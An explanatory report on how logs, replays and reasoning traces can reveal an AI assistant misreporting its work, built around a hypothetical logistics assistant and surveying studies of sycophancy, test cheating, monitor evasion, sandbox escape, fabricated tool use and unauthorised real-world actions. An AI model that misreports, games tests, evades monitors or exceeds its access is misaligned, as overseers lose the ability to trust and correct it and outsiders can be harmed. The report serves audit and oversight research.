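An agent may take different steps in the replay. The readiness assistant originally opened 25 reports. Without the officer's guess to agree with, it might try to open a twenty-sixth, and the transcript would not contain that file. The cell would therefore need a copy of the whole folder as it stood at 08:14. Tools that send emails or order spare parts are harder to handle, because a replay should not repeat those actions.

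Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to solve this at OpenAI by having a second language model imitate the tools. They tested the idea on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Given one real and one simulated continuation, another model had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one in only 11.6 percent of cases. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, when the imitator also had the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

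An invented vehicle report could look genuine and still give the wrong status, which would spoil a test about readiness figures. For the officer's question, a stored copy of 40 short reports would be cheaper and more reliable.

A record of an exchange cannot substitute for access to the model version that produced it. Replaying the exchange on a different version, such as version 3.2, would show only how that version behaves. After OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollback, ChatGPT users could no longer query the faulty version. Customers who rent access to a model depend on the supplier to keep old versions running, but those who run a model with downloadable weights can store a copy. If DoD replaces its models as quickly as Hegseth wants, a unit without a stored copy would have to run its replays soon after an incident or secure continued access in its contract.

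### OpenAI's replays of real conversations

OpenAI already uses replay on a large scale, mainly for forecasting. Its researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, automatically remove identifying information, and delete the last reply. A new, unreleased model then writes a replacement. Other models grade these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the results to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way to check the forecast.

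OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, however, the replays did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

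The worst forecasting error shows why a replay must closely match the live conditions. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its original behavior. This is the same check as leaving the officer's figure in. It showed that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one, and that changes in what users asked mattered less.

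A model is also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test than an invented one. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, but nearly all of the traditional evaluations. A sycophancy measurement built from officers' real questions should therefore be more trustworthy than one built from exam questions.

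The 20 categories don't include sycophancy. The closest are reinforcing a user's delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence. The design also tests different models on the same user messages, but a sycophancy test must vary what the user says and keep the model the same. OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a model in use, and the same setup could presumably run both versions of a question.

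The privacy safeguards limit what the replays can cover. The ChatGPT part of the study used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it would have excluded the logistics cell's exchanges on both grounds. If a model defers to someone because they have said they are a colonel, removing personal details might also remove that cue. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, though sycophancy is probably much more common than that.

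Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this method as a way for governments and independent researchers to study realistic use. The method would help estimate how sycophantic a model is in general, but could not explain a particular reply to a particular officer.

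### Detecting sycophancy from the reply alone

There is good evidence that a reply can reveal some sycophancy without a replay. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to recognise one kind of sycophancy from the text of a single reply. The software did not receive the user's message, the model's name or the answer the model would otherwise have given.

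The researchers began with 600 everyday topics in 12 areas of advice, such as diet, money and relationships. They asked each of 17 models 30 times whether a given choice was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80 percent of the answers agreed. In new conversations, the user then expressed the opposite preference and asked the same question, again 30 times. A reply counted as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side. This contrastive probing produced 290,460 labelled responses. The rate of switching ranged from 5.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 percent for Mistral 7B.

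Jiang and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Guessing scores 50 percent. The best detector averaged 70.1 percent across five families of models and classified 64.7 percent of replies correctly. It scored 88.1 percent on Mistral's models, but no detector exceeded 65.1 percent on the GPT or Gemini families. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest GPT model in the study, all the detectors did about as well as guessing. Two general-purpose language models without special training averaged 59.0 and 53.6 percent.

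Detectors performed worse on unfamiliar models, averaging 66.7 percent on the model family they had trained on and 59.5 percent on other families in one comparison. They did much better when trained on several families at once. The best method then reached 87.3 percent on unseen open-source families and, after training only on open-source models, 79.5 percent on GPT models. The two experiments used different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues still regard detection on unseen models as an open problem.

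These results show that a single reply can contain evidence of sycophancy. An auditor with thousands of stored replies could use such a detector to choose which ones to replay first, although the number of false alarms would depend on how common sycophancy is. Comparisons are still needed, because the detector's training labels came from asking each model the same question with and without the user's preference.

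It is also uncertain how well the method would transfer to the logistics cell. The researchers told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of a reply, which removed obvious clues such as "I like your choice", so real replies may be easier to classify. But a reply such as "Yes, about 90 percent" contains very little text to analyse, and the topics in the study had no correct answer.

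Some of the replies labelled as sycophantic may have been reasonable advice. Jiang and colleagues argue that a switch can only be sycophancy, because the user has supplied no relevant information, but on some topics the user's preference is relevant. Whether a hobby is good for someone, for example, depends partly on whether they enjoy it. Switching was most common in education, relationships and the workplace, where personal preference often matters, and least common on environmental topics.

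### Whether people perceive the flattery

All of these measurements leave out what the user noticed. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that sycophancy means seeking a person's favour, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies. The studies used invented personas, questions such as "Are you sure?", misleading keywords, misleading text about images, or a second model as judge. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling the result "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless a study also measures human perception.

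Users react to sycophancy in different ways. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating, and some worried that it encouraged bad decisions. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation. People who post about chatbots are not typical users, and the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the study shows the range of reactions better than it shows how common each one is.

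Some of these users evidently did not trust their impression of a single reply and had worked out their own versions of a paired test. They proposed ideas they knew were bad, pretended to be someone else, or asked another model the same question.

For readiness figures, the objection is mostly about the name, and "agreeableness bias" would describe the 15 points equally well. The staff will plan around vehicles it doesn't have whether or not the officer felt flattered, and an officer who is pleased with the answer is a poor judge of whether it was independent.

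The objection is stronger when the flattery is in the tone. Suppose the assistant praised the officer's excellent grasp of the fleet and then correctly reported 70 percent. The formula would show no effect, because the figure did not change. If the record kept the full wording of each reply, investigators could compare the amount of praise with and without the officer's guess, but they would have to ask officers how the praise had affected them.

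## What must a record contain to reveal misreporting?

An investigator doesn't need to replay anything to show that the assistant's claim to have checked 40 reports is false, because the claim conflicts with existing facts. The difficulty is ensuring that something other than the assistant has recorded those facts.

The assistant told the duty officer that it had checked all 40 reports and that about 90 percent of the vehicles were ready. An investigator can compare claims like these with the assistant's actions, with the facts, and with the evidence the assistant had when it replied, but each comparison needs a separate record.

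### The claim against the actions

To test an assistant's claim that it checked all 40 reports, an investigator needs a record of its tool calls and their results. The record must identify the file opened in each call, because an assistant that opened 24 reports once each and another report 16 times would also have made 40 calls. It must also include what each call returned, because a file server can return an error message or only the first few lines of a file.

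Proving that something did not happen takes a complete log. If the assistant also had a search tool that returned text from the reports, or if another program had pasted some of them into the prompt, a log of 25 file openings would not prove that 15 reports went unread. Someone has to list every way a report could reach the model and ensure that each one is logged. The software that runs the tools should write the log, because the model could make mistakes or leave things out.

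"Checked" is also vague. Smyth and colleagues accepted reading a single line as enough, but staff who expect the assistant to read every report to the end would have to log how much of each file the tool returned.

### The claim against the world

Checking the 90 percent figure requires ground truth, which here is the same dated copy of the 40 vehicle reports that a replay would use. The cell should keep that copy where the assistant cannot write to it. An assistant that can edit the folder might mark vehicles as ready while tidying up, and the folder would then match the assistant's reply. Similarly, when a coding agent writes both a program and its tests, the tests can pass even if the program doesn't work.

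Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show whether the agent misreported them. In the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations "or possibly lies", and that the agents had invented most of the addresses. Only a few dozen emails reached a person. An agent that said it had contacted 300 people could have pointed to 300 genuine attempts in its tool log, but the mail servers' delivery records would have shown that the claim was false.

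The vehicle reports are also claims, and the mechanics who made them may have copied yesterday's entry. If the figure matters enough, somebody has to check the vehicles in person.

### The claim against the evidence in context

A model's context is everything it can read when it writes a reply, including its instructions, the conversation and the results of its tool calls. The 25 reports in the assistant's context described 8 broken vehicles, enough to rule out 90 percent.

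A full transcript can mislead an investigator because software for long-running agents often drops or condenses older material when the context fills up. Suppose the software had dropped the first ten reports before the assistant wrote its reply, and five of those ten described broken vehicles. The assistant would then have had reports of only three broken vehicles in its context, which is compatible with a figure as high as 92.5 percent. The transcript would still contain all 25 reports, so the assistant would look worse than it was. The investigator needs the exact text that the software sent to the model for the final reply.

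The three comparisons can give different results, as these variations on the officer's exchange show.

| What the assistant did and said | Claim of a full check, against actions | Figure, against the world | Figure, against its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened 25 reports, said it checked 40, gave 90 percent | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Opened 25 reports, said it checked 40, gave 70 percent | Conflict | Match | Match |
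| Opened all 40, three of them out of date, gave 70 percent when the truth was 62.5 | Match | Conflict | Match |
| Opened all 40, gave 90 percent | Match | Conflict | Conflict |

The second row is the most worrying for a staff that relies on spot checks. Of the 25 opened reports, 17 (68 percent) showed a working vehicle. An assistant that extrapolated from those reports would have said "about 70 percent" and been right. An auditor who recounted the vehicles would have found nothing wrong, and the staff would have kept believing that the assistant reads every report. The same extrapolation might be wrong on a morning when most of the broken vehicles were among the unopened files.

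In the third row, the assistant described its work correctly and followed its evidence, but the vehicle reports were wrong, so this is not misreporting. An investigator with only ground truth would see the same kind of wrong figure in the third and fourth rows and could blame the assistant for the mechanics' mistake.

### Why the assistant's own account is not enough

Suppose the cell logs only outputs. Its record for 3 December then contains the sentence "I checked all 40 reports and readiness is about 90 percent", with a time, a version number and perhaps a seal against tampering. The record accurately shows what the assistant wrote, but the sentence is false, and any seal guarantees only that nobody has changed it. A reader who wants to know whether anyone checked readiness that morning will find an official entry in which the assistant says it did, with nothing beside it to raise a doubt.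 If the figure then goes into a weekly summary, the next reader will not see that it began as a model's statement.

An easy improvement is to label each field with its source. For example, a record could list "Files reviewed, according to the assistant: 40" beside "Files opened, according to the file server: 25", and a simple program could flag the difference.

Some teams instead have the agent write a summary at the end of a job and file it as the record. This has the same fault, because the agent being audited writes the evidence. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the coding assistants' work reports they examined. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably fix this either.

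In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, by hacking into a simulated computer system. Each task had rules about which systems and methods were allowed, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model then read each run in full, both reasoning and actions, and marked any step that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cheating they had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat its counts as a lower bound on the amount of cheating.

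All five models tested (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*) attempted to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software for the answer. When the researchers then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half of the time.

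Some of those answers may have been sincere. AISI notes that models often admitted the action but called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. To answer "Did you cheat?", a model must judge its actions as well as report them. A question such as "Which reports did you open?" requires less judgement, and an investigator can check the answer against the file server's list. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models judge their own conduct unreliably than that they misremember their actions. The researchers could recognise unreliable answers only because they had a separate record of the run.

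*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the AI research group Transluce, describes plainer cases. In its tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. A list of the tools available to o3 was enough to refute these claims. When testers questioned them, the model tended to defend them with more invented detail. Transluce suggested a partial explanation, that o3's earlier reasoning is removed from its context between turns. When asked how it reached an answer, the model may then have nothing to consult and so make up a plausible story. If that is right, some self-reports would be unreliable even from a model with no inclination to mislead.

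### Error and dishonesty

A false statement is an error if the speaker believes it and dishonest if the speaker believes it is false. To tell which a person has made, investigators look for motive and for what the person knew. For a language model, researchers have to define belief as something they can observe, usually the model's answer when the prompt gives it no reason to answer differently.

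*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test built on this idea. The test first elicits the model's belief with plain questions, then puts the model under pressure in a situation where a false answer would be convenient, and compares the new statement with the belief. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate score for accuracy, which is what many earlier tests of honesty had in effect measured. A model that repeats a mistaken belief under pressure is inaccurate but honest, while one that contradicts a correct belief is accurate but dishonest.

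Larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty, and leading models often lied when pressed. The test dates from March 2025, and the models it covered have since been replaced. Accuracy and honesty are still distinct, so a logistics cell can't assume that a more knowledgeable assistant will report its work more truthfully.

*The MASK Benchmark* has more than 1,500 examples in six groups, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises. One group tests whether a model that has already stated a falsehood will stand by it. Another tests whether a model will invent statistics. The group closest to the officer's case gives the model specific facts in its instructions while encouraging it to tell the user something else. This group has no belief questions because the facts are already in the context.

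A field record would support the same inference if it preserved the evidence the model had, the pressure on it and its exact statement. In the officer's exchange, the evidence is the text of the opened reports and the list of which files were opened. The pressure could be the officer's guess, or a standing instruction such as "keep replies brief and reassuring". If the log left out the standing instructions, a reply the contractor had encouraged could look like the model's own doing.

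Investigators may still need to find out how the assistant interpreted its evidence. They could replay the exchange up to the point of the reply and ask neutral questions, such as "How many of these reports show a broken vehicle?" If the assistant answered "three" each time, the 90 percent would look like an error. If it reliably answered "eight", that would show that it could extract the number when asked, but not that it had done so at 08:14. If it did not count at all, it was careless rather than lying or honestly miscounting.

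The claim of a full check is more likely to be dishonest, because it requires almost no arithmetic. If the assistant answered "25" whenever the investigators asked how many reports it had opened, but "all 40" whenever the officer wanted confirmation, carelessness would be a much less likely explanation.

The distinction affects the remedy. If a model miscounts, the staff can give it a tool that counts, and its other statements may still be sound. If a model says whatever is convenient, the staff would have reason to doubt every assurance it gives, including those they cannot check.

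### What a reasoning trace adds

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer, can contain direct evidence of whether a false report was an error or dishonest. Halstead and Westover gave some code to o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and told it to work out the result by following the algorithm exactly as written. Models sometimes claim to have completed tasks of this kind that are beyond their abilities. Without a reasoning trace, an observer may be unable to tell whether the model hallucinated, wanted to please or meant to deceive. Halstead and Westover found that the reasoning of models like o3-mini frequently revealed intentional deception when they were given such difficult requests.

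The design of transformers, which underlie nearly all leading language models, gives a reason to expect useful material in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a transformer passes information through a stack of layers each time it produces a piece of text, and that results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the written text. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

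In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference paper on this work, describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing.

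In the logistics cell, a trace might read, "25 done, the rest are probably similar, the officer thinks 90, go with that." Unlike a list of file openings, this would show that the assistant knew the review was incomplete and that the officer's guess had influenced the figure.

A trace with nothing of the kind would establish much less. In AISI's cheating study, models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides at each step whether and how much to reason, rarely wrote anything before the actions the monitor had flagged. Other traces revealed more. In some, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

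The working-memory argument is also limited to long chains of reasoning, and the assistant could easily count 8 broken vehicles among 25 without writing anything down. Even a model that has to write out some reasoning can leave out the part an investigator wants. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (which steps it took). A trace could show every step of the readiness calculation but omit that the officer's guess determined how the assistant rounded. The paper's experiments used smaller models and harmless behaviours, so they show that such omissions are possible, but not how often a leading model makes them.

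*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the monitoring of reasoning into a sequence of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest unmet condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. These indicators would help an investigator decide how much to read into an empty trace. If the cell's version of the assistant usually wrote down its reasons, a trace that didn't mention the 15 unopened reports would be more informative than one from a version that seldom did.

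### What customers receive

The cell can store a trace only if the vendor supplies one. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogued what three vendors' documentation offered, mostly as it stood in May 2026.

| Vendor | Access to reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full text, a model-written summary or nothing, depending on the display setting and the model |
| OpenAI | Summaries and a count of reasoning tokens (pieces of text), but no raw trace |
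| Google (Vertex AI) | Reasoning viewable next to the reply in the Agent Studio console |

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. A unit that had never checked the setting would discover after an incident that its records contained no reasoning trace. With Google's service, someone would have to make sure that reasoning viewable in a console is also saved to the cell's archive.

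A summary of the model's reasoning can omit the evidence of misreporting. The reasoning might contain "the rest are probably similar", while the summary might read "reviewed the vehicle reports and estimated readiness". That summary would repeat the misreporting in tidier language, and the cell would have no original to compare it with. The cell should at least label stored summaries to distinguish them from full traces. OpenAI's token count is of some use because it shows whether the model did any written reasoning before it replied.

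Outside evaluators face similar restrictions. AISI had to exclude GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to their reasoning. But an organisation that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines can keep every word the model writes, which is an advantage for audit.

### Less to see in newer models

Better access may help less over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of leading models before their release, which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this matters because overseers need to follow what agents are doing and, after an incident, understand what happened.

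One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take an estimated 6 minutes. Tallying 40 vehicle reports is easier than either kind of problem, so a current assistant could do the officer's whole task with nothing useful in its trace.

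Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to reshape their reasoning on request. AISI's newer tests found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, so the tests are no evidence that the readiness assistant would censor itself.

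OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Wang and colleagues, tracked two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls its written reasoning. Reasoning without writing improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to a model's architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

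If they are right, the trend will be hard to avoid, because developers start by training a model mainly to predict text well. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading laboratory to publish how the link looks in its own models. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Such a design would weaken the working-memory argument, because results could return to earlier layers without going through the text.

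Records of actions can also miss misconduct. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 reports that the Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and that the 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

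That monitor had to judge what a series of actions was for. Comparing 25 file openings with a claim of 40 takes no such judgement, and it works even if the assistant writes no reasoning. The comparison would fail if the assistant opened all 40 files but ignored most of them, because the action log would then support the claim of a full check. The investigator would have to use the text that reached the model, which would include 12 reports of broken vehicles, and ask how the assistant could have arrived at 90 percent with those reports in its context.

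## What have investigators learned from searching AI logs?

A log of the files an AI opened can expose a false claim only if someone compares the log with the claim. In 2025 and 2026, several organisations searched large collections of AI transcripts, most of which they had kept for other reasons, for cheating, disobeyed instructions and unauthorised actions. None measured sycophancy in the strict sense, but much of what they found is close to misreporting. For example, a model that copies the answer to a test and submits it has in effect claimed to have solved the problem.

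### Cheating in test transcripts

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models on coding and hacking tasks and keeps a transcript of each run. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, reported that the centre had searched its old transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice, in a way that spoils the measurement.

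CAISI used language models to search the logs. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, early versions of the tool deliberately flagged too much, and might flag any internet search. Staff read the flagged passages, discarded the false alarms and tightened the instructions. Several models reviewed each transcript, and where they disagreed, staff checked whether a rule was unclear. The models struggled to tell from a transcript whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the result. It also gave them the intended solution where one existed, which made them much better at spotting solutions that differed from it.

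| Test | How models cheated | Logs with a successful cheat, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles with a hidden "flag") | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Looked up a later version in which someone had fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks, or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known flaws) | Overwhelmed the server instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

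The counts behind these percentages are small. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each attempted 498 tasks, o3 looked up later code twice and o4-mini got past the tests improperly on five tasks. That is 7 logs out of 2,490, so someone who read 100 of them at random would have had about a 25 percent chance of seeing at least one of the seven.

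CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts differ from test to test. This makes the rates a poor basis for ranking models. The highest rate comes from a test with only 15 tasks, a few of which had loopholes that several models found, so it probably reflects those tasks more than any model's tendency to cheat. A person confirmed every successful cheat counted, so there should be few false alarms, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed other cheats.

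Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess the flag without solving the puzzle, and no guess ever worked. A score sheet would record those runs as ordinary failures, because the guesses appear only in the transcripts. Failed attempts still matter to anyone studying what a model tends to do, and not just whether its score is valid.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different problem behind some failing scores. It reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times. Staff read a sample by hand, then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and finally ran keyword searches and model-assisted scans on some of them.

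Message counts were enough to locate the transcripts with the most serious fault, but investigators needed the text to explain them. About 30 percent of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95 percent of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had mostly entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate was therefore not a reliable measure of ability, because it had not engaged with the task in nearly a third of its attempts.

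UK AISI acknowledges that its scans for this review covered only some of the transcripts and did not include the models' reasoning, and that it validated them only with spot checks. The scans were also fairly expensive. Searching 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 at that rate. Scanning one message at a time was more reliable than scanning whole transcripts, but it cannot compare a claim with an action 50 messages earlier.

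The two institutes have since written a joint paper with other evaluators on how to analyze logs, which CAISI describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The paper breaks the analysis into steps, from preparing the log data to designing a scanner and repeatedly validating it. Its case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK institute built with Meridian Labs.

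In the UK institute's July 2026 study of cheating, models did not reliably reveal what they had done, either when asked or in their written reasoning. The institute's monitor labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. An investigator who searched only for confessions, or for reasoning about breaking the rules, would have missed much of what the monitor caught.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training details matter more. It does not treat cheating as proof of deceptive intent.

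One run came to light through a security alert. AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered the alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Event-triggered logging would have preserved this run, but a model that just looks up a solution online may not trigger any logging.

AISI also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but it can't be certain, because reviewers could mistake a well-disguised cheat for an honest solution.

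### An agent checked against its instructions

Conversations with the public usually include instructions to the model, though they have no intended solution. Nepal, Soh and colleagues used those instructions as the standard in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper for the 2027 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

The records came from a randomised trial in 2025. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to an agent built on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a survey form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the people who talked to the agent finished somewhat less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them. The original analysis did not use the conversations to find out why. However, the platform had logged every message with a time stamp, and the researchers had the exact system prompt for each study,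 so they could later examine what the agent had done.

The data contained 17,930 turns from 185 people, too many to label by hand. Two human coders independently labelled a sample of 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns, marking whether the agent had praised, advised, challenged and so on. Four language models then labelled turns from the same sample. For each label, the researchers accepted a model only if it matched the human answers about as well as the two coders matched each other. They set this rule before seeing any scores. One mid-priced model qualified for ten of the twelve labels, and the researchers used a more capable one for the other two.

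This testing was unusually careful, except that the answer key contained only turns on which the two coders agreed, so the models faced an easier test than the full set of conversations. The coders agreed least about whether the agent had challenged someone (0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because challenges were rare.

| Instruction | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
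| Don't be "overly agreeable" or validate automatically | Second | Praised or approved in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns |
| Get at least 15 responses from the user | First | Managed it in 7% of sessions |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check by counting, and none about its manner. The last two rows of the table complicate this, because the agent often broke both rules even though they are easy to count. The researchers acknowledge that a checkable rule may still fail. The more useful difference is that anyone with the log can notice a broken length limit, but nothing in the log points to a challenge the agent never made. More than half of the participants in the second study never received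 a challenge.

The first study's prompt had not asked for challenges, and the rate of challenges there was 1.1 percent. The instruction therefore seems to have had almost no effect, although the participants also changed between the studies. Praise fell from 84 percent of turns in the first study to about 52 percent in the second, which had the firmer warning. These figures include brief openers such as "Great". Without those, the agent still praised people in roughly a third of its turns in the second study.

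To check whether the praise was automatic, the researchers sorted it by what the participant had just done. The agent praised people about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing an obstacle, changing a plan or typing a few words, and 67 percent of the time after they committed to something. Because the rates were so similar, the praise looks more automatic than based on the merits of what people said.

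The study could not measure sycophancy in the strict sense because nobody can score whether a stranger has chosen the right career. Even with such a score, an investigator would need to replay the conversations with the person favouring a different career.

The team could link conversations to surveys, so it could also test whether any of this affected people. The amount of praise predicted none of the outcomes. In the second study, people whom the agent asked more often to make a decision reported more doubt at the end. This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But the agent tended to ask again when someone hesitated, so a participant's indecision could have produced both the repeated questions and the doubt. The researchers call this the best-supported explanation in their data but do not call it a cause.

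### Incidents that came to light late

Anthropic's main difficulty in a 2026 investigation was knowing which transcripts to search. During cybersecurity tests, several of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

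Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a sensible check on a scanner, but four cases are too few to estimate how many similar ones it would miss.

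The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The EU AI Act's minimum retention period for logs from high-risk systems is six months, so a company that deleted its logs at that point might have had no record of the incident left.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four categories of less serious conduct. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

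One case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected webpages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

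Anthropic notified the police of the false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). It had taken 81 days to detect and report the tip.

The tip is a clear case of misreporting, but it would probably have looked like a success in an ordinary log, because the model had an assignment involving webpages, found a form and submitted it. Anthropic's September scan might also have missed it, even if the transcript was among the 481 million, because the scan looked for incidents comparable to break-ins and Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe. To find false statements to outsiders, investigators would have to think of running a different search.

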